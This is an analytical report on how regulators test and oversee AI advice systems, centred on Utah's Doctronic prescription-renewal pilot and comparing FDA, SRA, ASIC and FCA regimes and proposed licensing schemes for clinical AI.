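About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that a third-party red-team report had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, though it did not name Mindgard. The office concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to "typical users", and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

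I think the second half of that answer is stronger than the first, because a hard stop does address an attacker who wants opioids, while the red-team report was never about typical users. The threat model for renewals would include someone who photographs a relative's pill bottle, or a patient who hides a side effect because she wants to keep taking the drug. Doctronic could settle most of the dispute by giving an outside team a copy of the renewal system to repeat the attacks on, with its record checks switched on and no real pharmacy connected.

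### The medical board asks for a suspension

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the state on licensing doctors, but it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members objected to the idea that renewals are a clerical task. Each one, they wrote, requires a doctor to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug is still working. Patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

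The state refused the next day. In Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and complained that the signers had acted outside a public meeting. They mainly argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care, because a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to review the results and future proposals.

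The argument about physician review is a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it depends on the reviewing physicians catching the system's mistakes, and nobody had tested that independently. It also doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, when renewals would reach pharmacies before a physician had seen them. The board and the state could have agreed to continue phase 1 but not start phase 2 until the board had examined the data.

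Two outside organisations later supported the board to different degrees. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the suspension in a letter of 13 May. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board on 25 June urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### The May memorandum

On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed new conditions in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Most of the document concerns whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record before renewing a drug. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but a medical record may also show falling kidney function, a new pregnancy, a bad reaction after one dose, or a specialist's decision to stop the drug.

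The office considered making the record (or a free video visit with a physician) compulsory, asking patients to provide one but letting them decline, or changing nothing. It chose to let patients decline, as long as Doctronic records the reason. One consideration was access, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might have no useful record to retrieve. Another was that human prescribers also often work with little information. Pharmacists in Utah can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days (or the quantity last dispensed) from their own records, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and busy clinics approve requests in batches.

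The comparison with ordinary practice is reasonable, since it would be strange to hold a pilot to a rule that no existing clinic meets. But its main weakness, as the office itself points out, is that Doctronic's system has only a text conversation, while a pharmacist can see the customer and may remember her, and an emergency doctor can examine her. The system also renews drugs for chronic disease, where changes over time matter most.

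The office also argued that a compulsory record would add only modest safety, because the formulary already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. This is harder to accept, because the office explains earlier in the same memo that kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins, and the formulary includes metformin and several statins. The office also describes the formulary as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes laboratory tests for some of the drugs on it.

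Those proposals are the most specific conditions in the memo.

| Drugs | Use | Proposed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs | Irregular heartbeat | Remove from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Preventing blood clots | Ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, interacting drugs and surgery before each refill; escalate if any answer is yes; require current laboratory results and regular physician visits |
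| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | Inflammation | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone | High blood pressure | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals, since the system was now being used in prescribing.

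### Did the conditions come from tests?

The office cites no test result for any of these conditions. It credits the drug safeguards to public comments by members of the pharmacy and medical boards, and to later advice from clinical experts. It found the liability clauses by reading the terms of service. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of an Associated Press report from July 2026, similarly attributes the removal of several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat, to complaints about safety.

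Expert comment was probably the better method here. Cardiologists already know that flecainide can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Few patients take the drug, so 250 random renewals might not have included it. Relying on the pilot to reveal the problem would have meant waiting until a patient was harmed.

But experts can also miss things. The clinicians who reviewed the formulary before launch left flecainide on it, and board members caught it afterwards. Consulting the board in 2025 would have brought that objection several months earlier.

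The new safeguards also need testing, because a system required to ask about bleeding may still misinterpret the answer. A patient on apixaban may say that her stools have been "a bit tarry" or that she bruised her arm on a door. The company could test the system with invented replies like these before any patient depends on the rule.

The office confirms in its list of contract changes that it removed flecainide and also butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. The list doesn't mention the other drug safeguards. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, lists improvements to the pilot that include clearer procedures for certain drugs, improved medical record requirements and new liability terms.

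### Results after five months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations.

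The published accounts give percentages but no case counts, which makes the results much less informative. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could be from about 84% to 95%. If it came from 1,000, the range would be about 89% to 93%. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

It is still possible to work out what the percentages would mean for every 1,000 requests.

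| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 |

Overall, the system and the reviewing physician agreed in about 85% of cases. Approving every request would have produced about 74% agreement, so the system identified at least some of the requests that the physician did not approve.

The two kinds of disagreement have very different consequences. In the 87 cases in the bottom row, the physician thought the system had been too cautious, which took some of a doctor's time. A regulator would worry about the 65 cases in the top row, where the system was ready to renew but the physician first wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Physicians wanted more than the system had gathered, or agreed that a doctor should take over, in 258 of the 1,000 cases, and the system would have renewed the prescription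 in a quarter of those.

Physicians' requests for more information are also relevant to the dispute over medical records, because some of the missing laboratory results may have been in a record that Doctronic hadn't retrieved. The state could check how many of these disagreements a full record would have resolved. That would be better evidence on the question than anything in the May memo.

### Who reviewed the cases

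Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. When one of them wouldn't approve a recommended renewal without more information, a second physician reviewed it too and usually judged the extra information unnecessary. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. In about 22 of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither physician accepted on the available information.

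The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the second review could only raise the score. Second physicians apparently did not recheck the renewals that the first had approved. If they had, and had objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 83% of the recommended renewals. In an even-handed review, the second physician would assess a random sample of agreements and disagreements without knowing what the first had decided.

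According to the slides for the medical board, clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, but the slides include no figures or method. Second opinions on only the disputed cases couldn't establish this, because doctors are most likely to differ on those cases. The office now expects companies to publish the disagreement rate for their system alongside a measured rate for pairs of human reviewers, which would make the comparison possible.

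Physicians also judged each case from the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that she had started taking ibuprofen, and the system's questions didn't remind her, the physician reading the conversation might see nothing wrong. The agreement requires reviewers to check the accuracy of the medication history, but they can't do that from a transcript alone. Telephoning a sample of patients would show how much the interviews miss. The reviewers also knew what the system had recommended, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

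Doctronic scored the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk to judge how much they mattered. In the state's three-month update, which drew on two monthly reports, all reported cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. This is only partly reassuring. Physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so the absence of incidents reflects both the system and its reviewers. The agreement also obliges Doctronic to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a hospitalized patient may not think to tell the company.

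The office had no strong evidence of benefit at that stage either. It had heard that patients liked being able to use the service at night and in other languages. It planned to measure most health and economic outcomes in later phases.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would reduce overcautious escalations. That would save physicians' time, but it would also change the product they had tested. If the adjustment removed all 87 unnecessary escalations and also 5% of the 193 justified ones, the agreement rate would rise, but about ten more patients in every 1,000 would get a renewal that a physician would have stopped. Any such change should restart the count towards 250. The office wrote in its data sheet that it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

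### Independent review

The slides list an independent evaluation and third-party validation of Doctronic's data, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review. The state doesn't appear to have published the review's results. The review would be most useful if outside physicians decided a random sample of cases before seeing the system's recommendation, using the patient's medical record where one exists.

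The state has also brought some of its critics into the process. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals. The state's advisory group on healthcare AI includes Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy professor who had criticised the Doctronic contract in a medical journal. She thought it was unclear who would be responsible for injuries, and warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Tuning the system to approve more renewals without retesting it would be an early example.

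### Legion Health and the October pilots

Utah has since approved other products under similar contracts, including Legion Health's system, which also renews existing prescriptions. On its page about the company's 12-month agreement, the Utah Department of Commerce says a shortage of mental health providers leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care.

Three more pilots followed in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne (Nolla Health), prescription refills (August AI), and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (Expect Fitness). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without a human reviewing each case.

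Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's, because its system diagnoses a condition and starts a treatment. In return, the state has limited Nolla to treating adults with milder acne, using creams and gels from an approved list. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and it can't prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects.

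The supervision is also stricter than in the 2025 Doctronic agreement, as the terms in the office's FAQ show.

| | Doctronic, as signed in October 2025 | New-treatment pilots, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | One physician | Two independent physicians |
| Needed to advance | 250 patients; no pass mark | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops, across hundreds of cases |
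| Long-term sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| After a serious failure | The office may demand a plan or end the agreement | Report within 24 hours and return to full physician review |

The 95% standard is an improvement, but whether a system meets it depends on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's recommended renewals would have failed on the first physician's opinion (91%) and passed if either physician's approval was enough (97%). Requiring two physicians helps only if the rules also cover disagreements between them.

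The rule on hard stops is better suited to judging safety than an average is. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must prevent the system from prescribing. But "hundreds of cases" may include very few patients with a hard stop. If 300 patients used the system and 15 had one, catching all 15 would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 18%. Nolla could supplement the real patients with a few hundred invented ones who mention a pregnancy or an allergy in different ways, sometimes late or indirectly.

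For future applicants, the state is adding clinical and technical evaluation by state-approved third parties. Stevens (2026) reported this and the October pilots in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The office says auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine the systems' decisions and stress-test their guardrails. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the wider programme. None of these state arrangements overrides federal medical device law.

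The medical board's slides mention about 40 further proposals. The office will need outside evaluators to keep up with that many, and it will have to compare products whose makers would each choose their own measures if left to do so.

### The end of the first year

Doctronic's agreement runs until late October 2026. The signed text allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the office's FAQ now refers to as many as two. The office must decide whether to grant any extension. It doesn't appear to have announced a decision, or that any group of drugs has moved to phase 2. Its latest published decisions on the pilot are the change to 250 prescriptions per medication group and the removal of the two drugs.

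Before extending the pilot, the office could publish the number of cases behind each percentage and a pass mark for each group of drugs. It could also publish whatever the independent reviewers have found, including any cases where they would have stopped a renewal that Doctronic's own physicians approved.

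## Test evidence in existing approval regimes

Utah needed a special contract with Doctronic because the state's licensing rules were written for prescriptions renewed by a person. Other regulators have mostly fitted advice software into existing rules. Device regulators approve a product for a stated use. Regulators of lawyers and financial advisers license a firm, which chooses its own tools and is responsible for what they do.

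A regulator can authorise a firm without approving its software. In February 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised LawFairy, an English immigration-law service. According to LawFairy's announcement (LawFairy, 2026), the authorisation belongs to LawFairy Services Limited, which serves clients. A separate company, LawFairy Limited, makes the technology and is not authorised. If LawFairy Limited licensed the software to someone else, the buyer couldn't claim that the SRA had approved it.

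A firm's licence also isn't tied to a software version. A law firm can usually replace the model behind its service and keep its licence, while a device maker may have to go back to the regulator first.

### When advice software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discuss the exclusion, which the FDA reinterpreted on 6 January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

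1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The pharmacy's painkiller adviser fails the third condition because it advises customers directly. Decision support for patients and caregivers is "generally device territory", according to a CITI Program guide to the rules. The same model might avoid regulation as a device if it showed a pharmacist the possible interaction and the source for it. Its accuracy would be the same in both cases, but the law treats them differently because the pharmacist is expected to catch mistakes.

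The January revision relies on that expectation a little more. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA now won't enforce device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But makers of excluded software don't have to show the FDA that clinicians check the reasoning. The Kenyan trials of AI Consult suggest makers should measure whether clinicians do, since clinicians there often didn't act on sound warnings.

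A maker can also stay outside device review by selling a general wellness product. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records arguments for and against this route from the committee's meeting on 6 November 2025. The psychologist Thomas Hull defended it for Ash, an app that helps people with stress and relationships and tells them it can't diagnose. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, objected that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection matters for testing because the maker chooses the app's label before anyone knows what problems users will bring to it.

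At the same meeting, the head of the FDA's device centre said the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health. In late 2025, applicants therefore had no FDA-approved AI therapist whose evidence they could use as a model. Her statement doesn't cover patient-facing language models for other conditions or later authorisations.

### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

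The FDA asks for more evidence for riskier devices. Makers of some devices only have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. For existing non-AI digital therapies that patients use alongside normal care, the agency requires software validation, a hazard analysis, suitable labelling and well-controlled clinical trials.

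The FDA gave its advisory committee a hypothetical product to find out what generative AI would add. *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the product as a prescription therapy chatbot for adults with major depression who aren't seeing a therapist. The committee then considered riskier versions that customers could buy without a prescription.

| Proposed use | Evidence and safeguards the committee wanted |
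|---|---|
| Prescription treatment for adults with a diagnosis | Trials with a better comparison than a waiting list, few exclusions, and measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms; testing that begins under a clinician's supervision |
| Sale without prescription to people with a diagnosis | Mild depression only; results as good as under supervision; a reliable check of the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
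| Diagnosis and treatment of depression without a clinician | High agreement with clinicians; proof that the system can rule out other illnesses; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or escalate when it is unsure |
| The same for several conditions | A very high standard of evidence, several kinds of assessment, and close monitoring in use |

The committee also wanted makers to report how often their system misses a safety event, such as a patient who is thinking of suicide. Most trials are too small to measure this well. If 20 participants express suicidal thoughts and the chatbot recognises all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

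Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wanted to collect more cases, asked the FDA to make companies open their systems to independent researchers, who could test them with simulated patients in crisis. This would be close to red-teaming, but the speakers suggested it in the public session, and the FDA hasn't made it a condition of approval. The agency separately expects makers of connected devices to test their security, but a device can pass a security test and still give dangerous advice to a patient who pleads with it.

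Trial results can also depend on the people supervising the software. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that his chatbot, Therabot, had reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. Trial staff monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it makes the result weaker evidence for selling the chatbot without such a team.

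The committee only advises the FDA, and it set no numerical thresholds. Its standard of "high" agreement with clinicians has no pass mark, and neither did Utah's first contract with Doctronic, which listed concordance as a measure. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, so makers also have one fewer general document to work from. They can still ask the agency about a particular product, but outsiders will find it harder to predict what the agency will accept.

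### Agreeing on updates in advance

Makers often update software faster than they can run trials, so the FDA lets them seek approval for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the expected changes, the tests each must pass and the risks each might introduce. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it accepts both, the maker can release any change that follows the plan without a new application.

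For the painkiller adviser, the plan might cover monthly updates to the drug interaction sheet. The chain would commit to testing each update on 299 emergencies, with no failures allowed, and on a fresh sample of routine questions. If an update failed, customers would stay on the old version. To prevent gradual drift, the plan should also require the chain to compare every update with the version the FDA originally approved.

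A plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so the chain couldn't use it to start treating children or recommending prescription drugs. Replacing the underlying model is harder to plan for, because the chain could name the tests a new model must pass but would have to do so before knowing what new mistakes that model makes. A change outside the plan needs a fresh review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

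Speakers at the November meeting disagreed about who should watch for problems between reviews. Jacobson thought developers should keep testing their own systems while the FDA audits how they do it. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the agency to examine how a system's behaviour might drift before the agency approves it, and Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could evaluate products that change constantly. A change control plan partly addresses Abrams's concern, since the FDA sees the test method in advance. But the maker still runs the tests and grades the results, unless the FDA requires an outside tester.

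### Garfield.Law

In England and Wales, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, but conducting a court case for somebody else requires authorisation. Garfield.Law conducts cases for businesses, helping them recover debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder letter to the papers for a small-claims trial. The SRA authorised it in May 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services purely through AI.

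The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) took eight months to authorise Garfield, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The SRA's announcement describes checks on how the firm reviews the quality of its work, keeps information confidential and avoids conflicts of interest. It doesn't mention red-teaming, the number of test cases or an error rate. Garfield's co-founder Philip Young told Legal Futures that the company had spent two years building and testing the system and could track the quality of its results mathematically. The SRA may have seen some of those results, but a competitor couldn't learn from the announcement how well its own system would have to perform.

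The limits on the product are much more specific. Garfield can't propose case law, the task in which language models have most visibly embarrassed lawyers. It also can't take any step that the client hasn't approved. Client approval is a better safeguard against factual errors than legal ones. A plumber can see that a letter gives the wrong date for an invoice, but he probably won't notice that it applies the wrong legal deadline.

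Lawyers therefore have to check the law. At launch, Young told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking all the output and planned to move to risk-based sampling once he was confident. Thomas (2026) reports in *Future of law* that a lawyer was still checking documents written with a language model in April 2026. Young said they rarely had to change anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

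The checks may be worth keeping even if lawyers rarely change anything. For example, lawyers might alter only one document in 100, but half of those alterations might prevent a client from losing a good claim. Garfield could give an independent lawyer the original and altered versions, without saying which was which, and count how often the alteration helped. That would be better evidence on whether to end the checks than how often lawyers intervened. Garfield would also have to plant some errors to see how many the reviewers miss.

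Garfield's record is encouraging but hard to interpret. In June 2026, Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* reported the firm's claim to have processed more than 600 cases and recovered about £500,000. The firm had won its first trial on 14 May, worth £7,000 to a freelance consultant who paid around £400 in fees. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* explains that a human barrister argued the case. Legal Cheek wrote that no lawyer had handled the work before trial, which is hard to reconcile with Young's account of lawyers checking documents. The total recovered also leaves out anyone whom the system wrongly told to give up, and those clients may never learn that the advice was wrong.

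### Who answers for the advice

If Garfield makes a mistake, named solicitors are responsible for it, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA repeated this principle for all its firms in *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice dated 17 August. Solicitors remain accountable for work that software prepares, must supervise it effectively and can face disciplinary action. The notice lets firms decide how to meet its standards, so it does not require them to test a system or to retest it when they change the model. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to the New Law Journal.

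This approach lets the SRA authorise different kinds of systems. LawFairy uses generative AI for conversation but fixed rules to determine whether someone qualifies for a visa. An SRA spokesperson told Thomas that the regulator had authorised it in the same way as any other law firm. Fixed rules make testing easier because the same facts always produce the same answer. But Sönke Lund, a lawyer quoted by Thomas, raises the problem that rules can miss exceptions. Everyone covered by a missed exception would get the wrong answer, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal the error.

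Firms, meanwhile, choose which tests to publish. Conclusive Legal, which launched in November 2026, has a solicitor check everything before it leaves the firm. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) quotes its founder as saying that the firm's AI found all but one of 152 issues planted in a document. If those were 152 independent cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. But they all came from one document, so the result is weak evidence of how the AI would perform on another client's contract. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which a solicitor has to spend time dismissing.

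The SRA can also relax a rule for a limited time. In April 2025 it gave the company Valla a two-year waiver so that its solicitors could carry out AI-assisted claims management, according to the SRA's *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The regulator has also commissioned research on whether legal services need a safe place to test new technology.

### Algorithm testing in Australia

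The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has had more detailed expectations for a decade. Its guide, *RG 255 Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), covers automated advice that reaches customers without a human adviser directly involved. A company needs a financial services licence to offer this advice, and the licensed company has to test its own algorithms.

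Private Banker International lists the test records involved: test plans, test cases, results, defect repairs and final results. A regulator that asks for these files can see whether the company chose its cases before the test and what it did about failures. According to Money Management's *ASIC sets guidance robo advice monitoring*, the draft guide also asked for documents explaining each algorithm's purpose and design, including its decision rules.

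A licensee should also be able to control and monitor changes to its algorithms and keep seven years of records of those changes, according to Mondaq's *Guiding financial advice providers through the digital age*. If it finds an error that is likely to cost clients money, it should be able to suspend the advice. It may then have to report a breach and compensate clients who lost money, according to a second Mondaq article. It can use its records to identify which customers used the faulty version.

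ASIC wrote the guide for algorithms whose rules can be drawn as a decision tree, which isn't possible for a language model. A licensee that uses a language model would instead need to keep the kind of log that red-teamers keep, including every conversation, because rerunning the version a customer used might not reproduce the advice they received.

The power to suspend is also harder to use. One wrong answer from a system with fixed rules proves that a rule is faulty, but a language model that normally works well will still make occasional mistakes. Suppose a pension adviser gives bad advice in 1% of conversations, and staff check 100 random conversations a week. They will find at least one mistake in 63% of weeks, so suspending the service every time would make it useless. If they suspend it only after finding four or more mistakes in a week, they will suspend a service that is working normally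 about once a year. If the failure rate rises to 5%, they will have a 74% chance of catching the change in the first week.

A licensee shouldn't have to wait for three more mistakes before acting on a serious one. If the adviser tells one customer to move her whole pension into a fraudulent scheme, the licensee has reason to stop the adviser immediately and find out how many other customers received the same advice.

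### Live testing in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) offers to help firms test AI under real market conditions. The service is voluntary, and firms compete for places, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025). The FCA works with a technical partner, Advai. The first group of firms explored uses including financial advice and debt resolution, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*.

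The second group began testing in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. The FCA names eight participants, including Barclays, UBS and Scottish Widows, the pension business of Lloyds Banking Group. It plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

Live testing addresses a weakness of the Australian approach, in which a regulator may see the test files only when it asks for them, by letting the FCA watch a firm choose its measures and discover which ones fail to predict problems with customers. According to FCA documents, the methods it is exploring include "output-driven validation". This appears to mean judging a system by what it produces, which suits language models because nobody can fully explain how they reach an answer.

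But taking part isn't a licence or a certificate of quality. The FCA selected the participants from volunteers, so their results may look better than the whole industry's would. Until the evaluation appears, outsiders can't see how many cases the firms tested, what went wrong or whether any system was withdrawn.

### The regimes compared

| | FDA device review | SRA authorisation | ASIC's RG 255 | FCA live testing |
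|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator permits | A product for a stated use | A firm | A firm | Nothing new; it helps firms test |
| Who tests | The maker; the FDA reviews the results | The firm; the SRA reviews its processes | The licensee | The firm, with help from the FCA and Advai |
| Evidence | Depends on risk; can include clinical trials | Quality checks, confidentiality, supervision and insurance | Test plans, cases, results and repairs; records of changes | Under development; covers evaluation, governance and monitoring |
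| Red-teaming required? | No general requirement | None announced | Not by name | None announced |
| Numerical pass mark? | No general one; each trial sets its own goals | None announced | None | None announced |
| After a failure | Report serious harm; correct or withdraw the device | Solicitors answer to clients and the SRA | Suspend, repair, report breaches and compensate | The usual financial rules apply |
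| After a model change | New review if the change is significant, unless an agreed plan covers it | No specific rule on retesting | Record the change and test again | Depends on the firm's own monitoring |

None of these regimes generally requires anyone to try to make the system fail, although Utah now does this with applicants' demonstrations. This probably matters least for Garfield, whose clients mostly want an accurate letter. It matters more for a therapy chatbot or a seller of painkillers, because some users will push for a harmful answer.

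Regulators of firms can manage without a pass mark partly because they rely on holding someone responsible if the advice causes harm. This works well when the client notices the harm and can trace it to the advice. A business will notice if it loses in court, but a saver who takes too much from a pension at 58 may not discover the mistake until she is 80, by which time the firm may have closed.

Software can also repeat one mistake for thousands of clients before anyone complains, whereas a human adviser who misunderstands a tax rule can see only a limited number of people each week. Insurance may not cover the extra losses, and the second Mondaq article warns that some policies exclude important parts of a digital adviser's business. A firm's licence therefore protects clients better when it also limits the product, as with Garfield's ban on case law.

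Abrams warned the FDA's committee of a different weakness in approving products, that a company could cite the agency's authorisation to avoid blame when an autonomous device harms someone. Under the SRA's rules, however, solicitors remain responsible whatever tool they choose.

All of this applies only to companies that enter a regime. General-purpose chatbots currently fall outside the FCA's remit, although a Lloyds survey found that 56% of British adults had used AI for financial questions in the previous year. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* cites that survey and a report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a tax-free British savings account with an annual limit of £20,000. The FCA has given itself three to six months to decide whether its remit should expand to cover such chatbots.

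## Proposals to license AI systems like human professionals

Device review suits software with one stated use, but a language model may explain a scan in one conversation and suggest a dose in the next. Three American proposals would treat such systems more like nurse practitioners. A system would pass an entry test, work under supervision, and then hold a licence that a regulator could restrict or revoke. All three concern medicine, but much of the argument about them also applies to law and finance.

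### An exam followed by a residency

Bressman, Shachar and Stern made their proposal in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), while Congress was considering the Healthy Technology Act, which would let AI systems prescribe medicines without human sign-off. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises why they think device review fits these systems badly. Developers update the models too often for a one-time review, and nobody can list every use in advance. A product may also combine one company's model with another's plug-ins, making it unclear who is responsible.

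Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a table of the steps:

1. The system takes "AI national board examinations", which test it on each function it will perform.
2. Accredited hospitals or clinics run a supervised pilot, the equivalent of a doctor's residency.
3. A licensing board decides which functions the system may perform, for which patients, and how closely a clinician must supervise each one.
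4. Each health system chooses which of those functions to allow on its own premises. It monitors the results and can switch the system off.
5. Every year the system retakes updated tests, and the board reviews its clinical results.
6. The board investigates complaints. It can demand a software patch or new guardrails, suspend or revoke the licence, and publish what it did.

Bressman and his colleagues would ideally have a federal digital board license AI systems, though the FDA could run the entry tests and state medical boards could handle discipline. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for high-risk functions. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy on lower-risk functions.

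In *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025), the developer would get its licence for the base model. This is a weakness because instructions, filters and retrieved documents can make a good model give bad advice. The local checks in step 4 would have to catch those problems, and a small clinic may not have the staff for them.

The table doesn't include red-teaming. A system that scored below the minimum for a function would not get a licence, but the table gives no minimum scores. The board could order new guardrails after a red team found a fault, but nobody would be required to look for faults.

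### An exam at the human median

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) addresses systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman explained the proposed licensing procedure to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors.

The AI would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it performed adequately, it would get a one- or two-year licence for particular tasks in that clinic. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

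The median is a higher bar than the one for human candidates, who only have to pass. But it would exclude few leading models, because they already score near the maximum on such exams. Most of the evidence would have to come from the supervised period, but Bergman doesn't specify the number of patients or the acceptable error rate.

One clinic could take years to supply that evidence for emergencies. If it sees 20 patients a day, it can review 299 cases in three weeks, enough to show a failure rate below 1% if there are no failures. But if only 2% of patients have an emergency, it would need about three years to see 299 emergencies, longer than the licence would last. To shorten this, several clinics could pool their cases, or actors could play patients with emergencies.

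Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers. The office's certification would bind the states, but they would keep control of supervision and scope of practice. STAT News (2026) counts more than 250 bills on clinical AI in at least 47 states. GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI companies are also lobbying for a single national framework.

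Bergman's account of the procedure doesn't mention red-teaming either. An exam score below the median or poor results under supervision would block the licence. He does want each health system to validate the AI on its own patients. He says hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, that a vendor's good results may not carry over to their own patients.

### A bill with deadlines

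*The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026) is a model bill for state legislatures, and its August version shows how an application would proceed. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model laws, has posted the text as a draft titled *Clinical AI Services Act*.

The company that runs the system would hold the licence. Class A covers services that don't rely on FDA clearance, class B covers FDA-cleared devices, and class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without a diagnosis. Each licence also has an autonomy level:

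| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Work that needs no licence, but the company wants one anyway, for instance to bill insurers |
| L1 | Advises on critical or time-sensitive conditions |
| L2 | Acts under a clinician who can intervene |
| L3 | Acts without a clinician supervising each case |

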